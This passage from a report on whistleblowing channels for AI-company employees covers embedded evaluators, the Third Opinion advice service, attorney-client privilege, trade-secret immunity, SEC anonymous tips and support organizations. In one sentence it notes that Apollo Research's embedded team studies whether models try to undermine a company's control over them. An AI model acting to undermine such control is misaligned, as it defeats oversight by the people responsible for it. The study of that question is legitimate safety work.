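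The dispute shows how little protection an employee gets from an informal understanding that she may talk to outsiders. It doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for reporting it, because none of the three describes their outside contacts as a report against the company. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns includes a right to report to government bodies but not to evaluators, and it lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as an example of misconduct. Whether an employee may tell METR something therefore depends on what her managers have authorized. The three researchers acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation.

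Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. To help an insider, the rule would have to name the organizations, say what kinds of information she may share, and stop the company from withdrawing permission after the fact. A written rule would also help OpenAI, which has a legitimate interest in keeping technical secrets from leaking through an evaluator, because it could say exactly which part of the rule an employee had broken. The attendee from the invented case could try to get her manager's permission by email, but if her manager helped decide to omit the result, asking would reveal what she planned to do.

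### Embedded evaluators as a reporting channel

Two weeks after news of the firings broke, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them now work in its offices. They are an obvious choice for an employee who wants to talk to an outside expert, since they understand the technology and can see many of the company's records. But neither company has clearly offered its employees the option of reporting to these experts in confidence.

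It is unclear whether METR may withhold an Anthropic employee's name from the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers could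 see that evidence was missing, but they could not check it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by announcing a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers agree.

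Apollo's terms matter most to an insider. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team may talk to employees, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

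This rule makes sense for ordinary research, because an employee may misremember something or describe a system she doesn't know well, but it works badly for a confidential report. Suppose the attendee told an embedded evaluator about the omitted test result under similar terms. If he asked the company to attest to it, he would expose her, just as a regulator would by asking about that one test. If he instead requested every result of that type, he could establish the finding without mentioning her, as long as his access covered those records.

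The scope of an outside assessment can be narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report could not mention a danger in an unreleased model, even without OpenAI's name for the model. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

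Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in some detail, and they include no confidential way for staff to contact its team. OpenAI must approve the team members and supplies their on-site devices. A message from an employee to one of those devices might be stored on a system that OpenAI can search.

The terms do provide one useful route around management. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes directly to the committee. A finding that started with an employee's tip could reach the committee even if the public never saw it. But the committee is still one of the company's own overseers, and it was also among the recipients of the three fired researchers' letter.

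Gyges objects to the whole arrangement because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. These ties would be a problem for an insider whose complaint concerned an evaluator's friend, though they don't mean METR would betray a source. The comparison with bank supervisors also fails on the point that matters most here, because a supervisor's authority comes from the law and not from the bank.

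### Legal power, protection and security

An independent body could still do some things better than either an embedded evaluator or a government office. It could accept reports about dangerous but legal practices, which a regulator may have to turn away. It could hear from staff at several developers and notice when they shared a concern about the same practice. It would also be more useful than a government office to an insider whose company was selling a flawed model to the military, because it would not be part of the government buying the model.

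An independent body's greatest weakness is that it could not make a company hand over anything. The attendee could prove little about the missing result unless she took documents with her, which could breach her contract. An embedded evaluator may be able to read the same documents without her removing them, but only with the company's permission. A law could give an independent body the power to demand records, though that would make it much more like a regulator.

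Insiders who report to an independent body may also lack legal protection. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers a report made only to a nonprofit. Europe offers a little more. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI tells staff that the law may protect disclosures to civil society organizations, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the employee has already reported to the company or an authority and neither took appropriate action in time, or when she reasonably believes that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. An insider who went to an independent body first could therefore lose protection she would have had by going to a regulator. Legislators could solve this by adding the body to the list of protected recipients. Until they do, it would be risky for a developer's staff to treat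 the body as a substitute for a regulator.

The body would also attract spies. Its files might contain the names of unhappy employees at several developers, along with descriptions of security weaknesses and dangerous model abilities. A foreign intelligence service could use the names to recruit people, and a company might want to see who had complained. Evaluators already face intruders. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

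The theft in March looks more like ordinary crime than espionage, and there is no sign in either incident that anyone was looking for whistleblowers. But METR considered both to be near misses and increased its spending on security. A new body with a small budget would face the same attackers while holding information that would do more damage if stolen. It could reduce the harm from a break-in by not asking for technical secrets in a first report and by not recording names, but it would then need another way to check that the sender worked at the company.

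## Getting advice before deciding to report

The worried attendee may not be ready to report to anyone. She thinks her colleagues were wrong to drop the test result, but she could be mistaken. The colleagues who could best correct her took part in the decision, and she can't describe the result to an outside expert without risking a breach of her contract. Pre-disclosure advice could help her judge the concern while she keeps every confidential fact to herself. It differs from three other things she might do:

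- She gives a tip when she sends information to a recipient so that the recipient will act on it. An adviser only answers her question.
- She leaks when she passes confidential information to someone who has no right to it, whatever her reason. Emailing the test report to a professor for a second opinion is a leak, even if all she wants is advice.
- In a legal consultation, she can usually tell a lawyer the confidential facts, but the lawyer probably can't judge whether the test result was alarming.

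### Why an insider might be unsure

A practice that looks wrong to one employee may be legal, common across the industry or already being handled by another team. In the invented case, leaving out one doubtful result may not break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, other developers may leave out similar results, and a security team the attendee has never met may already have fixed the problem.

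Real disputes about unpublished findings can be just as hard to judge. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing unfavorable economic research, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over the change. Companies have no general duty to publish their economic research, so a colleague with doubts would have had no obvious rule to check.

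The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) surveyed employees of frontier developers. Roughly half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. More than 90% couldn't name any organization that supports whistleblowers. People who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, so the figures may not describe AI staff in general.

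The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, once faced this kind of decision while helping to test GPT-4 for OpenAI. He thought the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He asked friends in the AI safety community for advice, then took his concerns to the board, and OpenAI dismissed him from the project. Labenz now donates to AIWI and says he would have loved to have its help at the time. Friends can give good advice, but an insider has to know the right people, and every friend they ask learns who is worried.

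### How Third Opinion works

OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced a free service for people in this position on 12 December 2024. OAISIS is AIWI's former name. Koch says his team developed the service with one of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process, which comes down to six steps:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential facts and nothing that points to her or her employer. It should concern frontier AI and a possible harm to the public interest that is not yet public.
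2. She submits it through GlobaLeaks, an open-source reporting tool that she reaches over the Tor anonymity network. AIWI stores no email address and can't notify her of a reply, so she has to log back in every day or two.
3. Staff arrange a call through anonymous calling software. She leaves her camera off, doesn't give her name, and works with them to refine the question. She also tells them what type of organization she works for, so that they can rule out experts with ties to it.
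4. AIWI recruits experts for that particular question. She can suggest people and controls who receives it, though by default she doesn't learn the experts' names.
5. Staff put the answers in her inbox and pass follow-up questions back and forth. *Launching Third Opinion*, the team's announcement on the forum LessWrong, adds that this can include a Delphi round, a method in which experts usually revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote.
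6. She decides what to do next. She can stop there, or ask AIWI to connect her with a support organization where she can discuss confidential facts under attorney-client privilege.

AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the insider asks. Answers can take several weeks, and AIWI's example allows three, which is as long as the deletion period. The insider would therefore be wise to keep logging in while she waits.

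The experts promise not to share the question, the exchange or the fact that the question came through Third Opinion, but they may let the question inform their own research. AIWI says it couldn't realistically ask for a stricter promise, because anyone expert enough to answer is probably already working on the subject. Experts must never advise an insider to break a contract. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

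AIWI's description of the service includes no figures on how many questions it has received, how many it has answered or what the insiders did afterwards, so it is hard to tell how well the process works. AIWI has good reason to keep individual cases secret, but a yearly total would be unlikely to expose anyone.

### Rewriting the attendee's question

The attendee might first ask, "My company hid this result. Is that wrong?", which gives away the confidential fact. AIWI gives a similar example. An employee called Tom knows that his company doesn't publish its evaluations, and he starts by asking whether his lab should. After the call, he asks instead what should determine whether a lab publishes such evaluations, when it should not, and what public precedents exist. The experts supply a standard, and Tom privately compares his company with it.

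The attendee could do the same: "Suppose a test for dangerous abilities gives an alarming result, but the developer doubts the test. When is it acceptable to leave the result out of a public safety report, and what should the developer do instead?"

Suppose two experts reply that the omission is defensible if the developer repeated the test, found a specific fault and told readers that it had excluded a result. They would be much more worried if nobody had repeated the test. They might add that telling the public and telling the government are separate matters. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a proposed US law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. The bill imposes no duty unless it passes, but the attendee can use it as a public benchmark.

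She can now ask whether anyone repeated the test. If someone did and found a fault, she may stop worrying. If nobody did, she has a specific objection to raise with her colleagues. In AIWI's example, Tom uses the answers to persuade his team to change its policy, and he never reports anyone.

Without the data, the experts can't tell whether this test was faulty. They also can't know whether the company told a regulator about the result, or whether the omission broke the law. Even industry norms are hard for them to judge. AIWI warns that answers about precedent rely only on public information, which excludes results that other developers have quietly left out.

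### Can a question be both useful and safe?

Third Opinion depends on the premise that a question can be specific enough to get a useful answer and general enough to reveal nothing. AIWI asks insiders to imagine a knowledgeable member of their own team reading the question. Could that person tell who had sent it? The attendee has at least three ways to word hers:

- She could ask whether developers should publish dangerous test results. Almost anyone in the industry could have written this, but the answer would probably be "usually", which doesn't help her.
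- She could use the version about a developer that doubts its test. Someone from the meeting might find it familiar, but it would also fit any other developer that has had an alarming result and distrusted it.
- She could add that the test concerned biological weapons, that the graders were inexperienced and that the safety report came out last month. An expert could give a much firmer opinion, but might also identify the company. If the company saw the question, it could narrow the source to the eight people at the meeting.

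The second version works because the problem is common. The more developers a question could describe, the more detail an insider can safely include. Someone who has seen something new can therefore safely include less. For example, AIWI's list of suitable concerns includes a developer making massive progress in automating AI research without informing the public. Only a few companies could be in that position, so even a vague question would point to one of them. Yet insiders have the fewest published standards to consult about new dangers.

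Follow-up questions can also reveal information. The attendee might list five possible reasons for omitting a result, including the real one, and ask the experts to comment on all five. If she then asked for more detail about only one, they might infer that it was the real reason.

An insider and her employer may also disagree about what is confidential. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers. He says he had removed the sensitive information and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028, but Aschenbrenner says that timeline was already public. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he says OpenAI found the material by going through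 his computer. OpenAI has said it disagrees with how he characterized its work.

An anonymous service might have kept Aschenbrenner's name out of the exchange, but it couldn't have decided whether that line was confidential. OpenAI also fired Mikita Balesni, who says he too had removed sensitive details. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals left everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is".

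Both men were editing material from their work, so they had to find and remove every sensitive detail. A question written from scratch is safer because it contains only what the insider chooses to put in. The attendee's second version doesn't say that any company has left anything out, so her employer would find it harder to call it a leak, though it might still try.

If a general answer isn't enough, the insider can give the details later under better protection. AIWI says it can introduce the same experts to the support organization advising her, where the law permits. She can also start with a lawyer, because Third Opinion accepts questions from attorneys. A lawyer who knows all the facts could help her decide which details to leave out, but may need her help to see which technical details would identify the company.

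### Delay, bias and the courts

Three weeks may be too long if a company is about to release a dangerous model. AIWI says it will try to move faster when time is short, but it still has to find experts and get them to accept its terms. Someone who believes a danger is imminent should probably speak to a lawyer straight away. Unless the model's release is close, waiting is less risky for the attendee because the safety report is already out.

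An expert might also guess which company the question came from. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a specialist in biological testing may know who runs which tests. The risk grows if the attendee suggests an expert she has met, because he might recognize her concern or the way she writes. AIWI's main protection is to remove identifying details from the question before anyone outside sees it. AIWI's terms forbid the expert to pass the question on, but he could still work out where it came from. The terms also let him use the question in his research, provided nobody could tell from the result that the conversation took place.

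Critics could reasonably worry that the advisers lean toward alarm. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and it says experts take part because they care about responsible AI development, which may make them quicker than most to see a danger. AIWI says it shares the developers' interest in avoiding false alarms and hopes the answers will reassure insiders. The attendee can reduce this risk by suggesting at least one skeptical expert. She can also use one of AIWI's suggested wordings to ask what would make the behavior more or less worrying, which invites experts to argue against her.

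Another adviser was much more open about his views. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered confidential calls to current and prospective staff at five AI companies. He runs AI Lab Watch, which tracks what developers do about safety, and he believes developers have incentives to mislead people both in public and internally. Callers would know they were getting a critic's opinion, but they would also have to trust him personally. When a commenter asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret, he said he couldn't really provide any, though another commenter vouched for him. He presented the calls as an experiment that would last at least a month, and it is unclear whether he still offers them.

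Third Opinion requires less trust from insiders because it never needs their names, but its conversations with them lack legal privilege. *Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court could force the team to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted. The team responds that these conversations should contain nothing confidential or personal. That would protect the company's secrets, but the records could still show that somebody at an AI developer was worried about a particular subject on a particular date.

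AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes seeking legal counsel before speaking up as the safest path. But AIWI's home page, which warns that most insiders look for support far too late, puts expert opinions before legal advice. The order matters little if the insider's question for the experts is harmless, but an insider who can't tell should see a lawyer first.

### Advice lines outside AI

Callers to Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, describe their situation and get free, confidential advice about their rights and how to raise a concern. New Law Journal's *Protecting whistleblowers as employers ignore concerns* (2025) explains that they speak to an adviser who has legal qualifications or experience and is supervised by a solicitor. AIWI notes that Protect is not a law firm but can put people in touch with specialist lawyers.

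Unlike AIWI, Protect publishes figures on how many people use its service. Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 3,589 new cases in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, and 19,645 phone calls and emails. Of the people who gave feedback, 89% said they better understood their rights and options, and 84% found the advice helpful or very helpful. Protect cautions that it received few responses compared with the number of people it advises. People who had a good experience may also have been more likely to reply.

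Most callers contact Protect after they have spoken up. In 2025, 71% reported suffering retaliation for raising concerns. One of them, whom Protect calls Georgia, worked in luxury retail. She reported through her employer's internal channel that her manager was overcharging a customer and keeping the money, and she asked the company to keep her identity secret. The company made her repeat the allegation in front of the manager and dismissed her the next day. She called Protect only when the deadline for a legal claim was approaching. She won a five-figure settlement with its help, but advice before her report might have led her to choose a different route.

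An advice line can also tell people about organizations they hadn't considered reporting to. Another caller took a concern to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, and said they hadn't realized this was an option before contacting Protect.

If the attendee worked in London, Protect could explain whether British law was likely to protect her and help her plan what to say to her manager. It would be less useful for judging the test result. Health and social care accounted for 27% of its cases in 2025 and education for 13%, and AIWI says most whistleblower support organizations have no AI experts on staff. She might therefore use both services, telling Protect what happened at work and asking Third Opinion only the general question. Protect earns much of its income by training and advising employers, so before she gives any details, she could ask whether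 her company is a client.

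## What a lawyer can and cannot keep secret

The worried attendee had to remove every confidential fact from her question to Third Opinion, but she can usually include them when she talks to a lawyer, because attorney-client privilege lets her refuse to reveal the conversation, even to a court. The privilege protects only the conversation itself. If her employer learns some other way that she disclosed its secrets, it can still sue her, and a separate federal law on trade secrets removes only part of that risk.

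### Whose privilege it is

The federal judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, lists three conditions for attorney-client privilege. The communication must be between a client and her lawyer, they must intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. Strassberg and Spillane, of the law firm Goodwin, add that the privilege covers someone about to become a client, and that it continues after the relationship ends and after the client dies.

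Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. California's Evidence Code, reproduced on the website Legalfina, lets her refuse to disclose her conversation with her lawyer and stop the lawyer from disclosing it.

A company can be a client too. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug maker's lawyers had questioned its staff about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The court held that the answers were privileged because the employees had given them so that the company could get legal advice. The company is the client in such a case, so if the attendee confides in her employer's lawyers, the employer can read what she told them and choose to pass it on.

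This also limits what she can tell an outsider. Suppose a company lawyer advised the eight people at the meeting on whether they could leave out the test result. The privilege over that advice belongs to the company, so she can't waive it. Her own lawyer would probably stop her from repeating the advice. She can still describe the result and point out that the safety report omits it, because those are facts.

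### Conversations and facts

Under oath, the attendee could refuse to answer "What did you tell your lawyer about the test?" but not "What did the test show?" In Upjohn Co. v. United States, the Supreme Court reasoned that privilege therefore leaves an opponent no worse off than if the client had never spoken to a lawyer. The tax authorities could question Upjohn's employees themselves, and had already interviewed about 25.

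The Victim Rights Law Center's *Attorney Client Privilege Work Product and Confidentiality* (2023) explains that even a nod counts as a communication if the client means it to tell the lawyer something. People sometimes read too much into the rule that privilege does not protect the underlying facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on that rule when she sought the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her claim.

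A lawyer's notes may also be protected by the work product doctrine, which covers material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Courts are particularly reluctant to make lawyers hand over notes of what someone said to them, because those notes also show what the lawyer thought was important.

### How a client loses the privilege

The most common way to lose attorney-client privilege is to share the conversation with someone else. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defense and later gave the results to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents of the exchanges. Judge Rakoff ruled that none of them was privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' conversations, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his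 lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he also gave up privilege over that information.

Other courts may not follow this ruling. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends it against critics who compare a chatbot to a cloud-based word processor. The paper also describes two federal courts that protected AI-assisted material as work product. In both cases the litigants were representing themselves, so the decisions offer little protection to an insider who has no lawyer yet and only wants to think a problem through. AI insiders have another reason to be careful, because the company that stores the chat may be their employer.

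A client also has no privilege if she uses a lawyer to commit or plan a crime or fraud. The attendee's conversation is privileged if she admits that she has already copied files and asks how to defend herself, or if she asks beforehand whether copying them would be legal, but not if she asks for help selling them to a rival without getting caught. The exception applies to companies too, so a court could order the developer's lawyers to reveal their advice if the developer used them to plan a fraudulent safety report.

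California makes another exception when a lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This exception might apply if an insider tells her lawyer that a particular user is planning an attack, but probably not if she only has a general fear that a model could someday help a stranger carry one out.

Another exception applies to colleagues who hire a lawyer together. If two of them later sue each other, neither can keep what they told the lawyer out of that lawsuit.

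### A lawyer's duty and a nonprofit's promise

Lawyers also owe their clients a professional duty of confidentiality, which covers much more than privilege does. According to the legal handbook *Attorney-client Privilege*, it usually extends to any information about a client that the lawyer learns during the relationship, including the client's identity. The duty forbids the attendee's lawyer to give her name to a journalist or her employer. But courts generally don't treat a client's name as privileged, so a judge may be able to order a lawyer to identify a source who wants to stay anonymous.

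A court can override even a sincere promise of secrecy from a nonprofit that employs no lawyers. The California Evidence Code's *General Provisions Relating To Privileges* (2007) begin with the rule that nobody may refuse to testify or produce documents unless a statute allows it. Statutes make exceptions for conversations with lawyers and doctors, among others, but not for those with whistleblower charities.

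Some nonprofits employ lawyers, whose legal advice can be privileged, but the privilege depends on what the lawyer is doing. A conversation with the same organization's press officer probably isn't privileged unless the press officer is helping the lawyer give legal advice.

### Telling a lawyer a trade secret

Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, deals with the risk that the attendee's employer sues her for revealing a trade secret. It gives her immunity under both federal and state trade-secret law if she meets three conditions:

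- She discloses the secret in confidence.
- She tells a lawyer, or tells a federal, state or local official, either directly or through someone else.
- Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Contractors can rely on the immunity as well. Since May 2016, employers have had to mention it in new confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that fails to do so can still sue, but it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee. An insider who sues her employer for retaliating against her over her report can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, provided she files it under seal.

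Courts have applied the immunity. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) reports what appears to be the first time a federal judge dismissed a claim under the 2016 act because the disclosure was to a lawyer. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* notes a later decision that applied the immunity to a state-law claim.

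The immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract. It covers disclosing a secret, but not breaking into a folder to find one. It also doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, so the attendee would not have immunity for sending a trade secret to the European AI Office.

### Dangers that break no law

The third condition causes the most trouble for AI insiders, since releasing a dangerous model may be legal. An employee who asks a lawyer about such a release still has privilege, because privilege doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. But if she tells the lawyer a trade secret without suspecting a violation, she has no immunity for that disclosure.

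California's SB 53 protects some reports about dangers that are legal, but federal immunity would not cover a trade secret in such a report. If a safety tester were sued for including one in her report to the state Attorney General, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but a court would have to agree.

Her lawyer could look for a law the company may have broken. The statute requires only a suspected violation, so an insider who turns out to be wrong can still qualify. AIWI argues that a company that knowingly fails to adopt reasonable safeguards could be liable under existing laws, and lists SB 53, two computer crime statutes and the Wire Act. SB 53 is the strongest candidate in the attendee's case because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The computer crime laws mainly target people who break into systems, and it is unclear how far they apply to a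 developer whose customer does so. The Wire Act concerns betting, so AIWI may have meant the federal wire fraud law.

A simpler solution is for the attendee to tell the lawyer about the missing result but leave out the technical details. What she says may still be confidential under her contract, but her employer would find it harder to call it a trade secret.

### Filing an anonymous tip through a lawyer

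A lawyer can also pass on a report without naming the person behind it. The SEC has the most detailed rules for this, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024):

1. The insider fills in the SEC's tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies her identity and checks the form for completeness and accuracy.
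3. The lawyer submits the information to the SEC without her name and certifies that these checks are done.
4. The lawyer keeps the signed form. If the SEC is concerned that she may have knowingly lied, it can request the form, and the lawyer must provide it within seven days. She has to agree to this in advance and can't withdraw her consent.
5. If she claims an award, she must give the SEC her name, and it must verify her identity before it pays her.

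The SEC (2010) said it proposed these requirements to deter false submissions. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's roughly 27,000 tips to two people. It's unclear whether those two used lawyers, but few lawyers would vouch for thousands of tips from one client.

Anonymous tips to the SEC can earn awards. According to the National Law Review's *Can I Submit an Anonymous Tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office*, almost a quarter of the people who had received awards by 2016 had reported anonymously. This figure covers only award recipients, so it doesn't show whether anonymous tips succeed more or less often than others.

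Once the SEC knows who she is, she is no longer anonymous, and her confidentiality has exceptions. Under a companion rule that FindLaw reproduces, the SEC can reveal identifying information to a defendant when a court case requires it, and can share it with prosecutors, other regulators and foreign authorities.

The SEC rule *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also bars anyone from enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to keep someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation. The rule makes an exception for certain information from lawyers' work for their clients, which could include what the company lawyer said at the attendee's meeting.

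The attendee's lawyer could write to the Attorney General or another authority in the same way, but the SEC's procedure wouldn't bind that authority. The lawyer would need to ask first whether the authority accepts reports from unnamed clients and what it would do if it wanted the client's name.

### Technical experts

A lawyer who can't judge the missing result can hire someone who can. Rakoff notes that a highly trained professional may act as a lawyer's agent within the privilege, a principle that goes back to a 1961 case. California's code allows the client and lawyer to involve other people when reasonably necessary for the consultation. A model rule reproduced by Open Casebook covers anyone "employed to assist the lawyer" in giving legal services.

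AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* says that bringing in experts this way protects the communications from subpoenas. This is broadly right, provided the lawyer needs the expert's help to give legal advice. If the attendee's lawyer asks a biologist whether the omission made the safety report misleading, the exchange should be privileged. If the attendee emails the biologist herself, their exchange isn't privileged, even if she later forwards the reply to her lawyer.

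Trade-secret immunity is less certain here, because section 1833(b) mentions lawyers but not the experts they hire. The lawyer should therefore give the biologist only the technical details needed to answer the question.

### Lawyers in other states and countries

The California Law Revision Commission quotes the American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, as finding that every US jurisdiction protects confidential conversations between lawyers and clients. But Miller & Chevalier's *Legal Privilege* warns that each of the 50 states has its own rules, which can differ from the federal ones in important ways.

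In California, the privilege covers lawyers licensed in any state or country, and anyone the client reasonably but mistakenly believes is a lawyer. A London solicitor's advice could therefore be privileged in a Californian court, but the solicitor might not be allowed to represent the attendee there and might not know enough about SB 53 to advise her. She should ask any lawyer where they are licensed and which country's law they can advise on. AIWI describes Psst's legal consultations as "barred in California", which in American legal usage normally means that the lawyers are licensed there, not that the consultations are banned.

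An insider in Paris who wanted to report to both the SEC and the European AI Office might need two lawyers. Before the lawyers shared her information with each other, they would have to check that each country's courts would treat the exchange as privileged.

### If the lawyer is subpoenaed

A developer that sues over a leak may subpoena the attendee's lawyer. In California, the lawyer then has to claim the privilege for her unless she has given other instructions, and a judge decides whether the claim is valid. The lawyer may have to hand over whatever isn't privileged, which could include company documents and possibly the attendee's name. AIWI's *LASST* describes a legal defense fund that can help pay for responding to subpoenas.

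If she filed an anonymous tip with the SEC, her lawyer's files also contain a signed form that connects her to it. The lawyer would have a good argument that the form is privileged. An opponent could reply that she signed it knowing the SEC might ask to see it.

### Files, a conversation and a friend

The attendee's risks depend heavily on how she first tells someone. If she forwards the test report to a lawyer, her covering message is privileged but the report is not, and a court can still order her to produce it. If she sends it only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, she has immunity for disclosing the trade secrets in it. Her employer could still argue that she broke her contract by copying the report, or that she had no right to open it.

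Prison is a much smaller risk for someone in her position. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that she intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. That might describe someone who downloads a thousand files before joining a rival, but not an employee who sends one report to a lawyer out of concern for the public. AIWI advises people contacting the fund to omit from their first message anything that might breach an employer's confidentiality rules, and to avoid using work devices, email or networks. The attendee would do better to ask a lawyer before copying anything.

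If she instead describes the report aloud in a private meeting, the conversation is privileged and no document has left the company. The lawyer's notes have strong protection too. She might still be disclosing a trade secret, so the limits on immunity apply, but she can leave out the technical details. She also has less evidence, which matters little if the lawyer takes the case to a regulator that can demand the report by name, but a great deal if the recipient is a nonprofit that can't.

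If she tells a friend first, that conversation has neither privilege nor trade-secret immunity, and a court can make the friend testify about it. The same is true if the friend is a lawyer, unless she is consulting him as one. If she speaks to her own lawyer the next day, that conversation is privileged, but it doesn't protect what she told the friend. She can lose the privilege if she then repeats the lawyer's advice to the friend. California has a separate privilege for confidential conversations between spouses, but she still wouldn't have immunity for telling her husband a trade secret.

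## The organizations that help AI insiders and who pays for them

The worried attendee knows what she can safely tell a lawyer, but she still has to find one, and she may lose her income if the company finds out. A support organization is a nonprofit or law firm that advises, represents or funds insiders, whether or not they report. This excludes newspapers, which have little use for a source who decides to keep quiet, and the SEC's award programme, which pays whistleblowers only after their reports lead to a penalty.

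The table compares six support organizations that an AI insider might turn to. It draws mainly on AIWI's directory and the organizations' own pages.

| Organization | Founded | Staff | Where it helps | Cost to the insider | Best-known work on tech or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | 2024 | Ten people, including three volunteers | Worldwide | Free | Third Opinion, its expert advice service |
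| Psst | 2024 | Five employees in 2025 | US and UK; its fund is global | Free | Microsoft's AI contracts with oil companies |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 2024 | Small remote team | US legal issues | Free advice | Advocacy over OpenAI's restructuring |
| The Signals Network | 2017 | Led by Delphine Halgand-Mishra | Worldwide | Free | Whistleblowers from Twitter and Uber |
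| Whistleblower Aid | 2017 | Two full-time in 2019, more since | US; works with other lawyers abroad | Free, except a small share of SEC awards | Whistleblowers from Facebook and Twitter |
| Government Accountability Project | 1977 | Team of specialist lawyers | US | Reduced rates, sometimes free | Study of legal protections in frontier AI |

### Finding the right organization

AIWI mostly refers people to others who can help them. It started in early 2024 as OAISIS and is a project hosted by Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German support organization. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former tech entrepreneurs, run AIWI. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that he had volunteered as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival, before working as a consultant and starting a software company. His team spoke to about 170 AI governance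 researchers and some insiders before launching its first service.

The right organization depends on the case. Psst doesn't take cases that involve classified information, so an insider whose company hid a flaw in a model it was selling to the military might do better with Whistleblower Aid, which handles national security cases. Another choice is WHISPeR, a US legal program that has represented Edward Snowden. An insider in Berlin could get free legal advice from Whistleblower Netzwerk.

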